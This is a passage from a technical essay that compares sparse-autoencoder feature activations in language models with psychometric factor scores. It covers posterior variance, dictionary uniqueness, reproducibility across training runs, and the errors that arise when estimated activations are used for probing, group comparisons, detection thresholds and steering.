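Let μ = E[f | x] be the posterior mean and f̂ the output of any encoder. Writing the error as (f − μ) + (μ − f̂) and squaring it gives

E‖f − f̂‖² = E‖f − μ‖² + E‖μ − f̂‖² + 2E[(f − μ)ᵀ(μ − f̂)].

Both μ and f̂ are functions of x, so μ − f̂ is the same for all cases with the same x. Among those cases, f − μ averages zero. The last term therefore vanishes, which leaves

E‖f − f̂‖² = E‖f − μ‖² + E‖μ − f̂‖².

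The term E‖f − μ‖² is the posterior variance, summed over the features and averaged over inputs. It does not contain f̂, so no encoder can reduce it. The term E‖μ − f̂‖² is the avoidable error, which is zero if the encoder returns μ.

In the example with four tests of one ability, the regression score's error of 0.21 is all posterior variance. The Bartlett score's error is the same posterior variance plus an avoidable error of 0.05. Peeters shows that the regression score's mean squared error equals the trace of the posterior covariance matrix, so none of it is avoidable.

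For the single 0/1 feature that is active on 1% of inputs, the posterior variance is 0.0022. Therefore, 0.0010 of the lasso's error of 0.0032 is avoidable, as is 0.0063 of the best linear score's error of 0.0085.

Avoidable error includes the amortization gap, the bias from a penalty and the effects of a wrong dictionary. It also includes the error that comes from aiming at the posterior mode, which Mencattini and colleagues identify as the target of autoencoder training. For the 0/1 feature, an encoder that always found the mode would still have an avoidable error of 0.0006.

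These contributions do not simply add up to the total error. For the code (1, 1, 0) in the three-direction example, the ReLU encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) and sparse coding returns (0.8, 0.8, 0). The squared distance is 0.18 from the encoder's output to the sparse-coding solution and 0.08 from that solution to the true code. The encoder's total squared error is 0.50, more than their sum of 0.26, because both errors go in the same direction.

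The posterior variance can be much smaller than the variance given by the matrix V in Guttman's construction, because V depends only on means and covariances, whereas the posterior depends on the whole distribution of f. The two variances agree under normality. For the 0/1 feature, V is 0.0085, almost four times the posterior variance. We can build an alternative version of this feature that also has the right distribution by drawing a value from the posterior for each input. Two versions drawn independently this way have a correlation of about 0.78, compared with only 0.14 for two versions built from covariances and unrelated random numbers.

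### A known dictionary without noise

Suppose D is known and x is exactly Df, with few active features. Then x can determine f completely, even with more features than dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, use a requirement from compressed sensing called the spark condition. It holds for k active features if

Df = Df′ implies f = f′

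for any two codes with at most k non-zero entries. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition is equivalent to every 2k columns of D being linearly independent. This is possible only if 2k is at most p.

If the feature directions are random in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, any 768 of them are linearly independent with probability one, so every code with up to 384 active features is unique. O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder had about 36 active latents per input, far below that limit.

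If the strengths vary continuously, almost every code remains unique well beyond this limit. For a second code with a different support to exist, x would also have to lie in the span of a different set of columns. With random columns and fewer than p active features, the two spans overlap only in a smaller subspace, and x lies in that subspace with probability zero. The spark condition rules out even these exceptions.

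Under these conditions the posterior variance is zero, and all of an encoder's error is avoidable. The main synthetic tests of O'Neill and colleagues had three of 16 features active in eight dimensions and no noise, so they meet the spark condition for almost every dictionary. The one-pass encoder's errors there come from the encoder or the dictionary it learned, since x determines f. Recovering f from x can still take a lot of computation, because it requires finding which features are active.

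The three directions at 120 degrees show how much information the covariances leave out. Suppose each feature is active alone on 12% of inputs, each pair is active together on 4%, and none is active on the remaining 52%. An active feature always has strength 1. Each feature is then active on 20% of inputs, and because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the features are uncorrelated. The determinacy of each feature is 2/3, so by Guttman's bound two versions of the same feature can have a correlation as low as 1/3.

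Yet the subtraction rule described earlier recovers every such code from x. It works because any two solutions of x = Df differ by the same number in all three activations. The code (1, 1, 0) could become (1.3, 1.3, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.8, −0.2). Adding a positive number makes all three features active, and adding a negative number makes an inactive feature negative, so only one solution is non-negative with at most two active features. The low correlation of 1/3 comes from versions of the features that violate these two constraints, which a covariance matrix does not capture.

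The spark condition does not cover this case either. Any two of the three columns are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent, so the condition holds only for k = 1. If negative activations were allowed, the codes (1, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0, −0.4) and (0, −0.6, −1) would all produce the same x with two active features. Non-negativity rules out the last two.

### Noise and dense signals

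With noise, several codes are compatible with the same x, so the posterior variance is positive. The strengths of the active features are one source of uncertainty. The exact encoder for two features with a cosine of 0.6 multiplied the noise variance by 1.56. At a cosine of 0.99 the factor is 50, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produces a standard deviation of 0.35 in the estimate. A prior on the strengths reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Two columns can therefore satisfy the spark condition and still be almost impossible to tell apart in practice.

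The other source of indeterminacy is the support, meaning whether the feature is active. For the 0/1 feature, the posterior variance at a given reading is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the feature is active. It peaks at 0.25 near a reading of 0.79 and falls to 0.03 at a reading of 1. Indeterminacy is therefore concentrated in borderline inputs, whereas in a normal factor model the posterior variance is the same for every pupil. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.25, almost no readings would be borderline, and the posterior variance would be close to zero for almost all inputs.

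Signals that are active on most inputs can have the same effect as noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports evidence that such signals belong to the language model itself. The researchers took the dense latents of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, those active on more than a tenth of tokens, removed the subspace they span from the model's activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, which the model may need for every token.

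A dense signal does not always make the sparse code ambiguous. If the signal lies in a known subspace of r dimensions, a researcher can project that subspace out of x and the columns of D. The sparse code is still unique if the projected columns satisfy the spark condition, which now requires 2k to be at most p − r. If the dense signal instead spreads over all p dimensions, no dimensions are free of it, and the posterior variance is generally positive.

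### Too many active features

If more than p features are active, their columns are linearly dependent, so some nonzero combination of them adds up to zero. Adding a small multiple of that combination's coefficients to the code doesn't change x, the support or the signs. More precise measurement can't distinguish these codes, since they all produce exactly the same x. This is the closest counterpart to factor-score indeterminacy, because only the prior makes one of these codes more probable than another.

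Suppose all three features in the plane are always active, with independent exponential strengths that average 1. The true code is then (a, b, 0), or a version with the zero in another position, with the same unknown number t added to every entry. The prior density is proportional to exp(−3t) as t varies, so t has a posterior mean of 1/3 and variance of 1/9, whatever x is.

Sparse coding with a negligible penalty always chooses t = 0. Its mean squared error for each feature is

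1/9 + (1/3)² = 2/9,

of which half is posterior variance and half is avoidable. Adding 1/3 to all three activations would eliminate the avoidable half, but the code would no longer be sparse. The best linear score has a larger error, 1/3.

We cannot tell from the number of active latents whether a language model is in this situation, because researchers largely choose that number. If 1,000 features were really active in 768 dimensions, an autoencoder with K = 36 would still return at most 36 nonzero activations.

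### An unknown dictionary

When D is unknown as well, the posterior variance has an additional component:

Var(f | x) = E[Var(f | x, D)] + Var(E[f | x, D]).

The expectation and variance on the right are taken over the dictionaries that remain plausible given the training data. The last term measures how much the best estimate varies across these dictionaries, and it is zero if the data determine D. Its psychometric counterpart is factor rotation, not Guttman's construction.

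Sparsity can determine the dictionary too. Hillar and Sommer prove this for a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition and a sufficiently varied set of k-sparse codes. In that case, any other k-sparse factorization with the same number of columns can differ only in the order and scale of the columns. Rotating sparse codes usually destroys their sparsity, but rotated normal factors are still normal, so a normal factor model has no such guarantee.

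With random strengths, the guarantee holds if the data include k + 1 inputs from every possible support. For three active features out of 16, that is 4 × 560 = 2,240 inputs. For 36 out of 16,896, it is more than 10¹¹¹, whereas O'Neill and colleagues trained on 406 million tokens. Fewer inputs may also be enough. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, give guarantees that tolerate noise and allow some columns to be recovered even if the dictionary violates the spark condition or the data contain far fewer supports.

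*Position* applies the uniqueness theorem to TopK autoencoders. It argues that training pushes them towards exactly k active latents, perfect reconstruction, and an encoder that returns f when given Df. It concludes that together these properties would force different training runs to learn the same dictionary. However, when features outnumber dimensions and k is at least 2, the one-pass theorem shows that no TopK encoder can recover every k-sparse code exactly, so a real TopK autoencoder can at best approximate these properties.

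In the paper's synthetic test, the data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK autoencoders came close to recovering the true dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.97 between learned and true columns, while standard autoencoders averaged 0.63. If Hillar and Sommer's sample count for random supports also holds for this test's normally distributed activation strengths, the 50,000 inputs determine the dictionary with a probability above 95%. In that case, the standard autoencoder's low score is due to a failure of the method, not indeterminacy. Some of the failure may come from its ReLU, which can't output negative values, as half of the true activations were negative.

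### Retraining with different seeds

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, but researchers can train several autoencoders on the same data and compare them. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two training runs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Many of these had good descriptions, so interpretable latents are not necessarily reproducible.

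*Position* reports a more favourable result, an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched decoder columns of TopK autoencoders trained on language-model activations. The two results are hard to compare because an average of 0.80 can include many latents with cosines below 0.7, and because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder column whose cosine with the latent's own was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several types of autoencoder with 16,384 latents each. HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder to work with several values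 of K.

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Increasing the number of active latents (k) made TopK dictionaries less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. We would expect this from uniqueness theory, because the spark condition becomes harder to satisfy as k grows.

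Disagreement between runs does not prove indeterminacy, however. Indeterminacy requires different dictionaries that fit equally well, but runs can also disagree because training stopped at solutions of unequal quality. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss function. More training reduces the unstable share, but in the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

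Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different choices of directions within the same subspace. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, eight active at a time. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered the plane.

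The spark condition explains why these 20 features are a problem. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so when two of the 20 are active, other pairs can produce the same contribution to x. Inputs with only one of them active still contain evidence about its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions by grouping inputs with a single active unstable latent, so some of the disagreement was avoidable even for these features.

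In GPT-2, unstable latents also occupied similar subspaces in different runs, and a classifier trained on one run's decoder columns could identify unstable latents in another run almost as well as in the run it was trained on. But those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable latents, and the smaller number of unstable latents may explain part of that difference. A subspace of that size restricts the latents much less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable latent.

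A reproducible dictionary can also be wrong. If absorption lowers the training loss, every run may learn it. In *Position*'s synthetic data, agreement between runs rose with recovery of the true dictionary, and TopK did better on both. But on real models, Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found L1-trained ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK. The synthetic test gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and TopK the correct K, which nobody can do for a language model.

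### Do the three senses of indeterminacy apply?

Peeters distinguishes uncertainty, distributional deviance and non-uniqueness, and shows that for regression scores all three depend on V. For a sparse-autoencoder encoder, they can occur separately.

In the three-direction example with at most two active features, the ReLU encoder estimates (1, 1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5, 0). The estimate differs from the true code, and the encoder's activations don't have the right distribution, since the true ones are always 0 or 1. Peeters calls these two problems uncertainty and distributional deviance. The encoder has both even though only one code fits the data. A psychometrician who finds that regression scores vary too little can infer that the factor is indeterminate, but the same finding for an autoencoder may only mean that the encoder is poor.

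Whenever the model allows several codes for the same x, the posterior variance is positive and no encoder can be right every time. The posterior mean then also has the wrong distribution. For the 0/1 feature, its variance is 0.0077 instead of 0.0099, and it takes values between 0 and 1. The posterior mode has a distribution closer to the true one, marking the feature as active on 0.88% of inputs instead of 1%, but it has a larger mean squared error.

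Peeters's theorem that indeterminacy vanishes with many indicators does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries. The theorem assumes a loading matrix of rank m (the number of factors), which is impossible when m exceeds p (the number of indicators).

A wider network does not necessarily help either. For uncorrelated features, the average determinacy of linear scores cannot exceed p/m, the ratio of dimensions to features. With four times as many features as dimensions, it is therefore at most 1/4, whatever the network's width. Adding dimensions would help only if the number of features grew more slowly, and researchers can't add dimensions to a layer that is already trained.

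Sparsity makes up for the missing dimensions by reducing the number of unknowns. Once we know which features are active, a typical input in the GPT-2 example has 36 unknown strengths and 768 observed numbers, so we again have a factor model with far more indicators than factors. But the theorem's reasoning also requires each new coordinate to add a minimum amount of information. If the columns have length 1 and the noise per coordinate is constant, the information about a feature's strength depends on the noise level and the overlap between columns, and does not grow with the number of coordinates, p.

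### Does a trained network have true activations?

The error split assumes that a true f exists. Synthetic data have one because researchers choose f before computing x. A language model computes x from text using known weights, and no list of feature strengths appears in that computation. Because different runs disagree, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask how far an estimate is from the true f. A similar doubt about factor scores follows from Maraun's argument that a factor model's equations do not single out one variable as the factor.

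The disagreement between runs is limited evidence for this view, because about half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment reappeared in nearly every run. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Something the network learned must therefore make many directions reproducible. This is evidence that D has preferred directions, but it does not establish that each latent has a true strength on each input.

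One reply is to define features causally, so that a direction would count as a feature if changing x along it has a specific effect on the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing stable latents worsened prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though stable latents were active only about two and a half times as often. This suggests that the ambiguous latents are mostly the ones that individually affect the output least.

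A causal test of a direction does not validate the activations, though. In Bal's synthetic audit, 17 of 22 features in a poor autoencoder had a closely matching decoder column whose latent never activated when the feature was present. The good autoencoder described earlier had only two such latents. Some of these latents worked very well for steering, in that adding their decoder column to the activation vector specifically changed the intended output. Switching the same latents off had no effect because they were already at zero. Bal also tested a published GPT-2 autoencoder on 83 concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those seven latents stayed inactive when its concept was present.

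To define a feature's strength causally, we also have to decide whether to use what produces x or what later layers read from it. If we use what later layers read, the true activation is a function of x, so its posterior variance is zero and all of an encoder's error is avoidable. A feature is then more like a component, which can always be calculated from the data, than like a common factor.

Under this definition, interference can be part of the true activation. In the three-direction example, suppose a later neuron projects x onto the first direction and applies a ReLU. For the code (1, 1, 0), the neuron's input is 0.5. If that input defines the feature, 0.5 is correct, and a sparse-coding estimate near 1 misdescribes what the network uses. This partly supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that a powerful encoder could find features the model never uses.

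Alternatively, we could define the strength by what the earlier layers wrote into x, for instance by how strongly they responded to a property of the text. Different earlier computations can produce the same x, so the posterior variance can be positive. An estimate near 1 could then be right even if no later neuron recovers that value.

Both definitions are hard to apply in practice. Two later neurons may read the same property along different directions, which would give the feature two true strengths. Measuring a feature's effect by removing it requires knowing how much to subtract. Projecting out the whole direction avoids that choice, but also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

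### Can the posterior variance be measured?

Neither Peeters, Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a posterior variance for the features of a real language model. That would require a distribution for f and a noise model, and a standard autoencoder specifies neither. BeFOND, the sparse-coding model of Vafaii and colleagues, assigns each feature a probability q of being active. This would give each feature a variance of q(1 − q), but that variance would be correct only if BeFOND's assumptions and approximations were correct.

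For the avoidable error, we can calculate a lower bound without knowing f. Suppose two encoders estimate the same features in the same units. Both are trying to match the same posterior mean μ, so

‖f̂₁ − f̂₂‖² ≤ 2‖f̂₁ − μ‖² + 2‖f̂₂ − μ‖².

The average of two encoders' avoidable errors is at least a quarter of the mean squared difference between their estimates. For the code (1, 1, 0), the ReLU encoder and sparse coding have a mean squared difference of 0.18, which gives a bound of 0.045. The true average is 0.29, so the bound can be far too low. If two encoders make the same errors, the bound is zero.

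No amount of data on x alone can give a similar bound on the posterior variance. In the example where all three features in the plane are always active with exponential strengths, subtracting the smallest activation from all three on every input gives a model with at most two active features that produces exactly the same x every time. The posterior variance of each feature is 1/9 in the original model and zero in the sparse one.

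## What errors follow when estimated activations are used as data?

A psychologist may use ability scores to predict exam results, and an interpretability researcher may train a classifier on estimated activations or compare them between two sets of texts. Both treat estimates as true values. The same estimates can lead to a correct answer in one analysis and a wrong one in another.

### Scores as predictors and as outcomes

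Psychometricians call it factor-score regression when an analyst first computes factor scores and then uses them in a regression. Suppose an exam result depends on ability as y = βf + u, and ability depends on hours of tutoring as f = γz + v. The noise in the tests has nothing to do with the exam or the tutoring. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. With one factor of variance 1 and a determinacy of ρ = 0.79, this gives:

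| Score | Covariance with f | Variance | Slope for the exam (true value β) | Slope for tutoring (true value γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | ρ = 0.79 | ρ = 0.79 | β | 0.79γ |
| Bartlett | 1 | 1/ρ = 1.26 | 0.79β | γ |

When scores are used as a predictor, the regression score gives the right slope because its covariance with the factor equals its own variance. The Bartlett score has the right covariance but too much variance, so its slope is too flat. When scores are the outcome, the slope doesn't depend on their variance, so only the Bartlett score gives the right slope.

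In the earlier example of an exam whose correlation with ability is 0.57, the regression score gives a slope of 0.57 and the Bartlett score gives a slope of 0.45. Both scores predict the exam equally well, with a correlation of 0.51, so the choice between them matters only to someone who reads the slope as the effect of ability.

*Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* gives the general condition for using scores as outcomes, which is again that WD equals the identity. Its own application violates this condition because it splits 12 ratings that family members give each other into nine components with linearly dependent loadings. Bartlett scores then need a generalised inverse, and WD is no longer guaranteed to equal the identity. Overcomplete dictionaries have the same problem because their columns are also linearly dependent.

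The paper also warns that the second regression's standard errors are too small because they ignore the error in the scores. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* (Andersson and Yang-Wallentin, 2020) found this problem to be mild in most ordinary regressions. Its simulations covered 3,780 conditions, with two factors and four tests per factor. When regression scores were used to predict the outcome, the average slope was 5% too small for continuous outcomes, 10% for counts and 21% for yes/no outcomes.

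The yes/no case is the closest to a classifier trained on activations. Part of the reduction in slope is unavoidable even with perfect loadings. If the log-odds of passing an exam rise by 2 per unit of ability, averaging that curve over the posterior for each pupil's ability in the four-test example reduces the slope to about 1.75. The flatter curve is the right one for predicting who passes from the score, but it understates the effect of ability itself.

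### Curved relationships and plausible values

Scores lose more information about curves than about straight lines. Suppose an outcome depends on f². Given a regression score, f is normal with mean f̂_R and variance 1 − ρ, so

E[f² | f̂_R] = f̂_R² + (1 − ρ).

The variance of f² is 2 and that of f̂_R² is 2ρ², so the score retains only ρ² of the variance of f², or 63% in the four-test example. Song and Hong extend this result to any curve by splitting the curve into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. A linear score retains ρᵏ of the variance of the order-k component, which is 50% for a cubic component at ρ = 0.79. With one factor, Bartlett scores have the same limit because they are multiples of regression scores.

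Song and Hong's remedy is to replace each score with several plausible values, which are random draws from the posterior. The analyst fits the curve to each set of draws and averages the results. Each set is one of Guttman's alternative versions of the factor, so it has the right variance.

The draws must depend on the outcome as well as the tests. If they used only the tests, their random part would be unrelated to the outcome, and the slope would be ρβ = 0.79β, the same error as with Bartlett scores. Song and Hong therefore draw the training values from the posterior given both the tests and the outcome. For new cases, whose outcome is unknown, they use only the tests.

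They tested the method in 18 conditions, combining three true functions (linear, quadratic and sigmoid), two levels of test reliability and samples of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Three factors had four tests each and explained half the variance in the outcome. Small neural networks learned the function, and a recovery score measured how well it matched the true one over a grid of factor values, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the results for 1,000 cases and the less reliable tests, where ρ was 0.82:

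| Input to the network | Linear | Quadratic | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.983 | 0.942 | 0.945 |
| Plausible values | 0.972 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Bartlett scores | 0.951 | 0.873 | 0.902 |
| Regression scores | 0.951 | 0.868 | 0.899 |
| Sum of the tests | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.896 |

For the two curved functions, plausible values closed more than four fifths of the gap between regression scores and true scores. The comparison slightly favours plausible values, because their result and the true-score result each average 15 networks, while the others average three. With 15 networks each, the lead over regression scores falls from 0.064 to 0.060 for the quadratic function and from 0.038 to 0.030 for the sigmoid. A conventional model that assumed the correct quadratic form did even better, at 0.972.

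Plausible values predicted the outcome no better than factor scores did, and often slightly worse. Song and Hong had expected an improvement when they registered the study. They later explained that factor scores already contain all the information the tests provide about the factors, so random draws can't add any. When they predicted openness from three other traits in personality data from 10,000 people, plausible values explained 5.4% of the variance, both kinds of factor score explained 5.3%, and the plain sum of the items explained 5.7%. The sum may have done better because the factor model fitted those data poorly.

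The ρᵏ law assumes normal factors, so it need not hold for 0/1 features. A 0/1 feature equals its own square, and any function of it is linear. Combinations of features are still detected less reliably than single features. If an encoder misses 20% of each of two features' activations, and the misses are independent, it detects both features on only 64% of the inputs that contain both. Plausible values could in principle help here too, but they need a posterior, which a standard autoencoder does not provide.

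### Probes trained on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activations. Scale bias does a probe little harm, because if a latent's activations are all 20% too small, the probe can give that latent a 25% larger weight. Missed activations do more harm, because no weight can restore a value that the encoder set to zero.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the largest such test, on 113 yes/no datasets. For each dataset they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the activation vector x, and scored each by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. The autoencoder probes did better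 on only 2.2% of datasets and had no average advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens, instead of its value at the last token, raised the share of wins to 19.6% on a subset of 60 datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all tokens. Other researchers had reported better results for autoencoder probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the findings need not conflict, since the studies differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines as well as in how they combine tokens.

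Several results suggest that missing information is the main problem. Autoencoders with more active latents gave better probes, while dictionary size mattered little. Replacing activations with on/off values did not help significantly, though this discards any useful differences in strength as well as removing all scale bias. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, it never activated on the phrase and its AUC was only 0.64.

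*Position* attributes the weak results to a reconstruction containing less information than x. A reconstruction can't contain more information than x, but a nonlinear encoder could still put the information in a form that a simple probe uses better. The experiments show that this rarely happens with current autoencoders.

Scale matters when researchers select latents by their average difference. A latent that rises from 10 to 11 ranks above one that rises from 0 to 0.5, even if the first varies so much that the rise means little. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness in their selection method. They kept the method because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that rescaling helps only when a probe uses fewer than 32 latents, and the probes in the 2026 study used 1,024.

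A successful probe is weak evidence that the activations are accurate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes on a few selected latents stayed accurate even when core parts of the autoencoder kept their random initial values. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Comparing groups of texts

When a researcher compares a feature's strength in two groups of texts, the estimated activations are the outcome, and shrinkage makes the difference between the groups look too small. If two groups of pupils differ by 0.50 in ability, for example, their regression scores differ by only 0.40. Testing more pupils makes this figure more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.50.

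Whether shrinkage distorts the ratio or the difference between two groups' activations depends on its cause. Suppose a feature is always active, with a strength of 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Multiplying both strengths by 0.79 preserves the ratio of 4 but reduces the difference from 1.5 to 1.19. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.25 from both preserves the difference but raises the ratio to 7.

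Neither error can create a difference between groups in which the feature behaves identically. Missed activations can create one if the encoder misses more of them in one group. For example, the "living room" latent misses every mention of living rooms in French, so its estimates would wrongly suggest that French texts never mention them. Interference can also create a false difference, because an overlapping feature that is more common in one group will change the estimates there.

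Posterior uncertainty adds noise to individual estimates that averages out in large groups. But an estimator that relies on a prior also pulls both groups toward the same mean. Drawing plausible values without conditioning the posterior on each text's group doesn't correct this, and the pupils' difference would still be 0.40.

### Deciding whether a feature is present

Researchers often count a feature as present when its latent exceeds some threshold. Scale bias doesn't matter if they set each latent's threshold using labelled examples, because the threshold can shrink along with the activations. A single threshold for all latents can miss features that the encoder underestimates. For example, at a threshold of 1, a feature of strength 1.2 is missed if the encoder estimates it at 0.95.

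Lowering the threshold can't recover activations that the encoder has already set to zero, so a researcher would have to return to the pre-activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured detection on synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, counting a latent as present whenever it was above zero. When more latents were active, the autoencoders missed fewer features but gave more false alarms, and no type detected the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct x from smaller subsets of their latents, detected features best but reconstructed x poorly.

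Posterior uncertainty causes some errors even when the encoder is perfect. For the earlier 0/1 feature that is active on 1% of inputs, the best threshold, 0.79, misses 20% of the activations, and 9% of its detections are false. If the feature is ten times rarer, the best threshold misses 39% of the activations.

These errors also distort counts. In a group of texts where the feature's true frequency is 5%, the threshold of 0.79 finds it in only 4.1%. A researcher who knows the detection rate r and the false-alarm rate a can correct the count:

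true frequency = (observed frequency − a) / (r − a).

The correction works only if both rates are the same in every group, and the French texts show how badly that assumption can fail.

### Setting a latent to a chosen value

To set latent k to a value c, a researcher usually adds (c − f̂ₖ)dₖ to x, where dₖ is the decoder direction. If the feature's true activation is fₖ, the intervention leaves it at

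fₖ + c − f̂ₖ.

When an intervention sets a latent to a target value, the result misses that target by the encoder's error. Suppose the true activation is 2 and a penalty has reduced the estimate to 1.75. Switching the latent off then leaves 0.25 of the feature in place. If the true activation is 1 but the encoder estimates it as 0, setting the latent to 2 produces 3. An encoder that returned the posterior mean would be right on average, but each intervention would still be off by an unknown amount.

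Adding a fixed amount of dₖ to x doesn't require f̂ₖ, but it doesn't control the final level of latent k. The researcher can instead replace x with the whole edited reconstruction. Latent k then contributes exactly cdₖ, but the errors of all the other latents also enter the model.

Scale bias returns if the researcher chooses c from the data, for instance by setting it to the latent's largest estimated activation. If all the estimates are too small, the intervention will be too small as well.

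*Position* summarises a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model toward a given concept better than raising a latent did. This is weak evidence of errors in the activations, since a poor decoder direction or the wrong choice of latent could also explain the result.

### Discovering unknown concepts

After the negative results on probing and steering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Position* replies that those tests all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, and argues that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified. In one of its examples, a researcher looks for concepts that predict how many readers click on a headline. The researcher correlates thousands of latents with the number of clicks and reads the descriptions of the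 top-ranked ones.

When researchers use latents to find concepts worth checking, the order of the latents matters more than the size of their activations. A constant scale error is therefore harmless, because it leaves correlations unchanged. Random errors also do less damage than they would in a measurement, because researchers can check each candidate on new texts with human labels. Even the latent that misses French would suggest "living room" as a candidate.

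The ranking still depends on how well the encoder estimates each feature. In the linear model, a score's correlation with the outcome is the factor's true correlation multiplied by √ρ, where ρ is the factor's determinacy. In Thomson's example, two factors have determinacies of 0.75 and 0.16. If the first has a true correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and the second has one of 0.5, their scores correlate with it at 0.26 and 0.20, so the weaker predictor ranks first. Missed activations can reorder latents in the same way. A researcher can therefore trust a strong result near the top of the list more than the absence of a concept from it.

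Some concepts have no corresponding latent. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe on the full activation vector detected large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation tests for that task. A search of individual latents would therefore have missed information that was present in the model's activations.

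Discovery is also possible without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. The latent responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe on x by looking at the tokens that activated it most. They grant that autoencoders have an advantage when several concepts matter at once, because a single probe merges them into one direction.

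The argument doesn't help with questions about how much a concept matters. Someone who has found that surprise predicts clicks may next want to know how many more clicks a surprising headline gets, or whether one newspaper uses surprise more than another. Answering these questions means estimating a slope or a group difference, and a constant scale error changes both.
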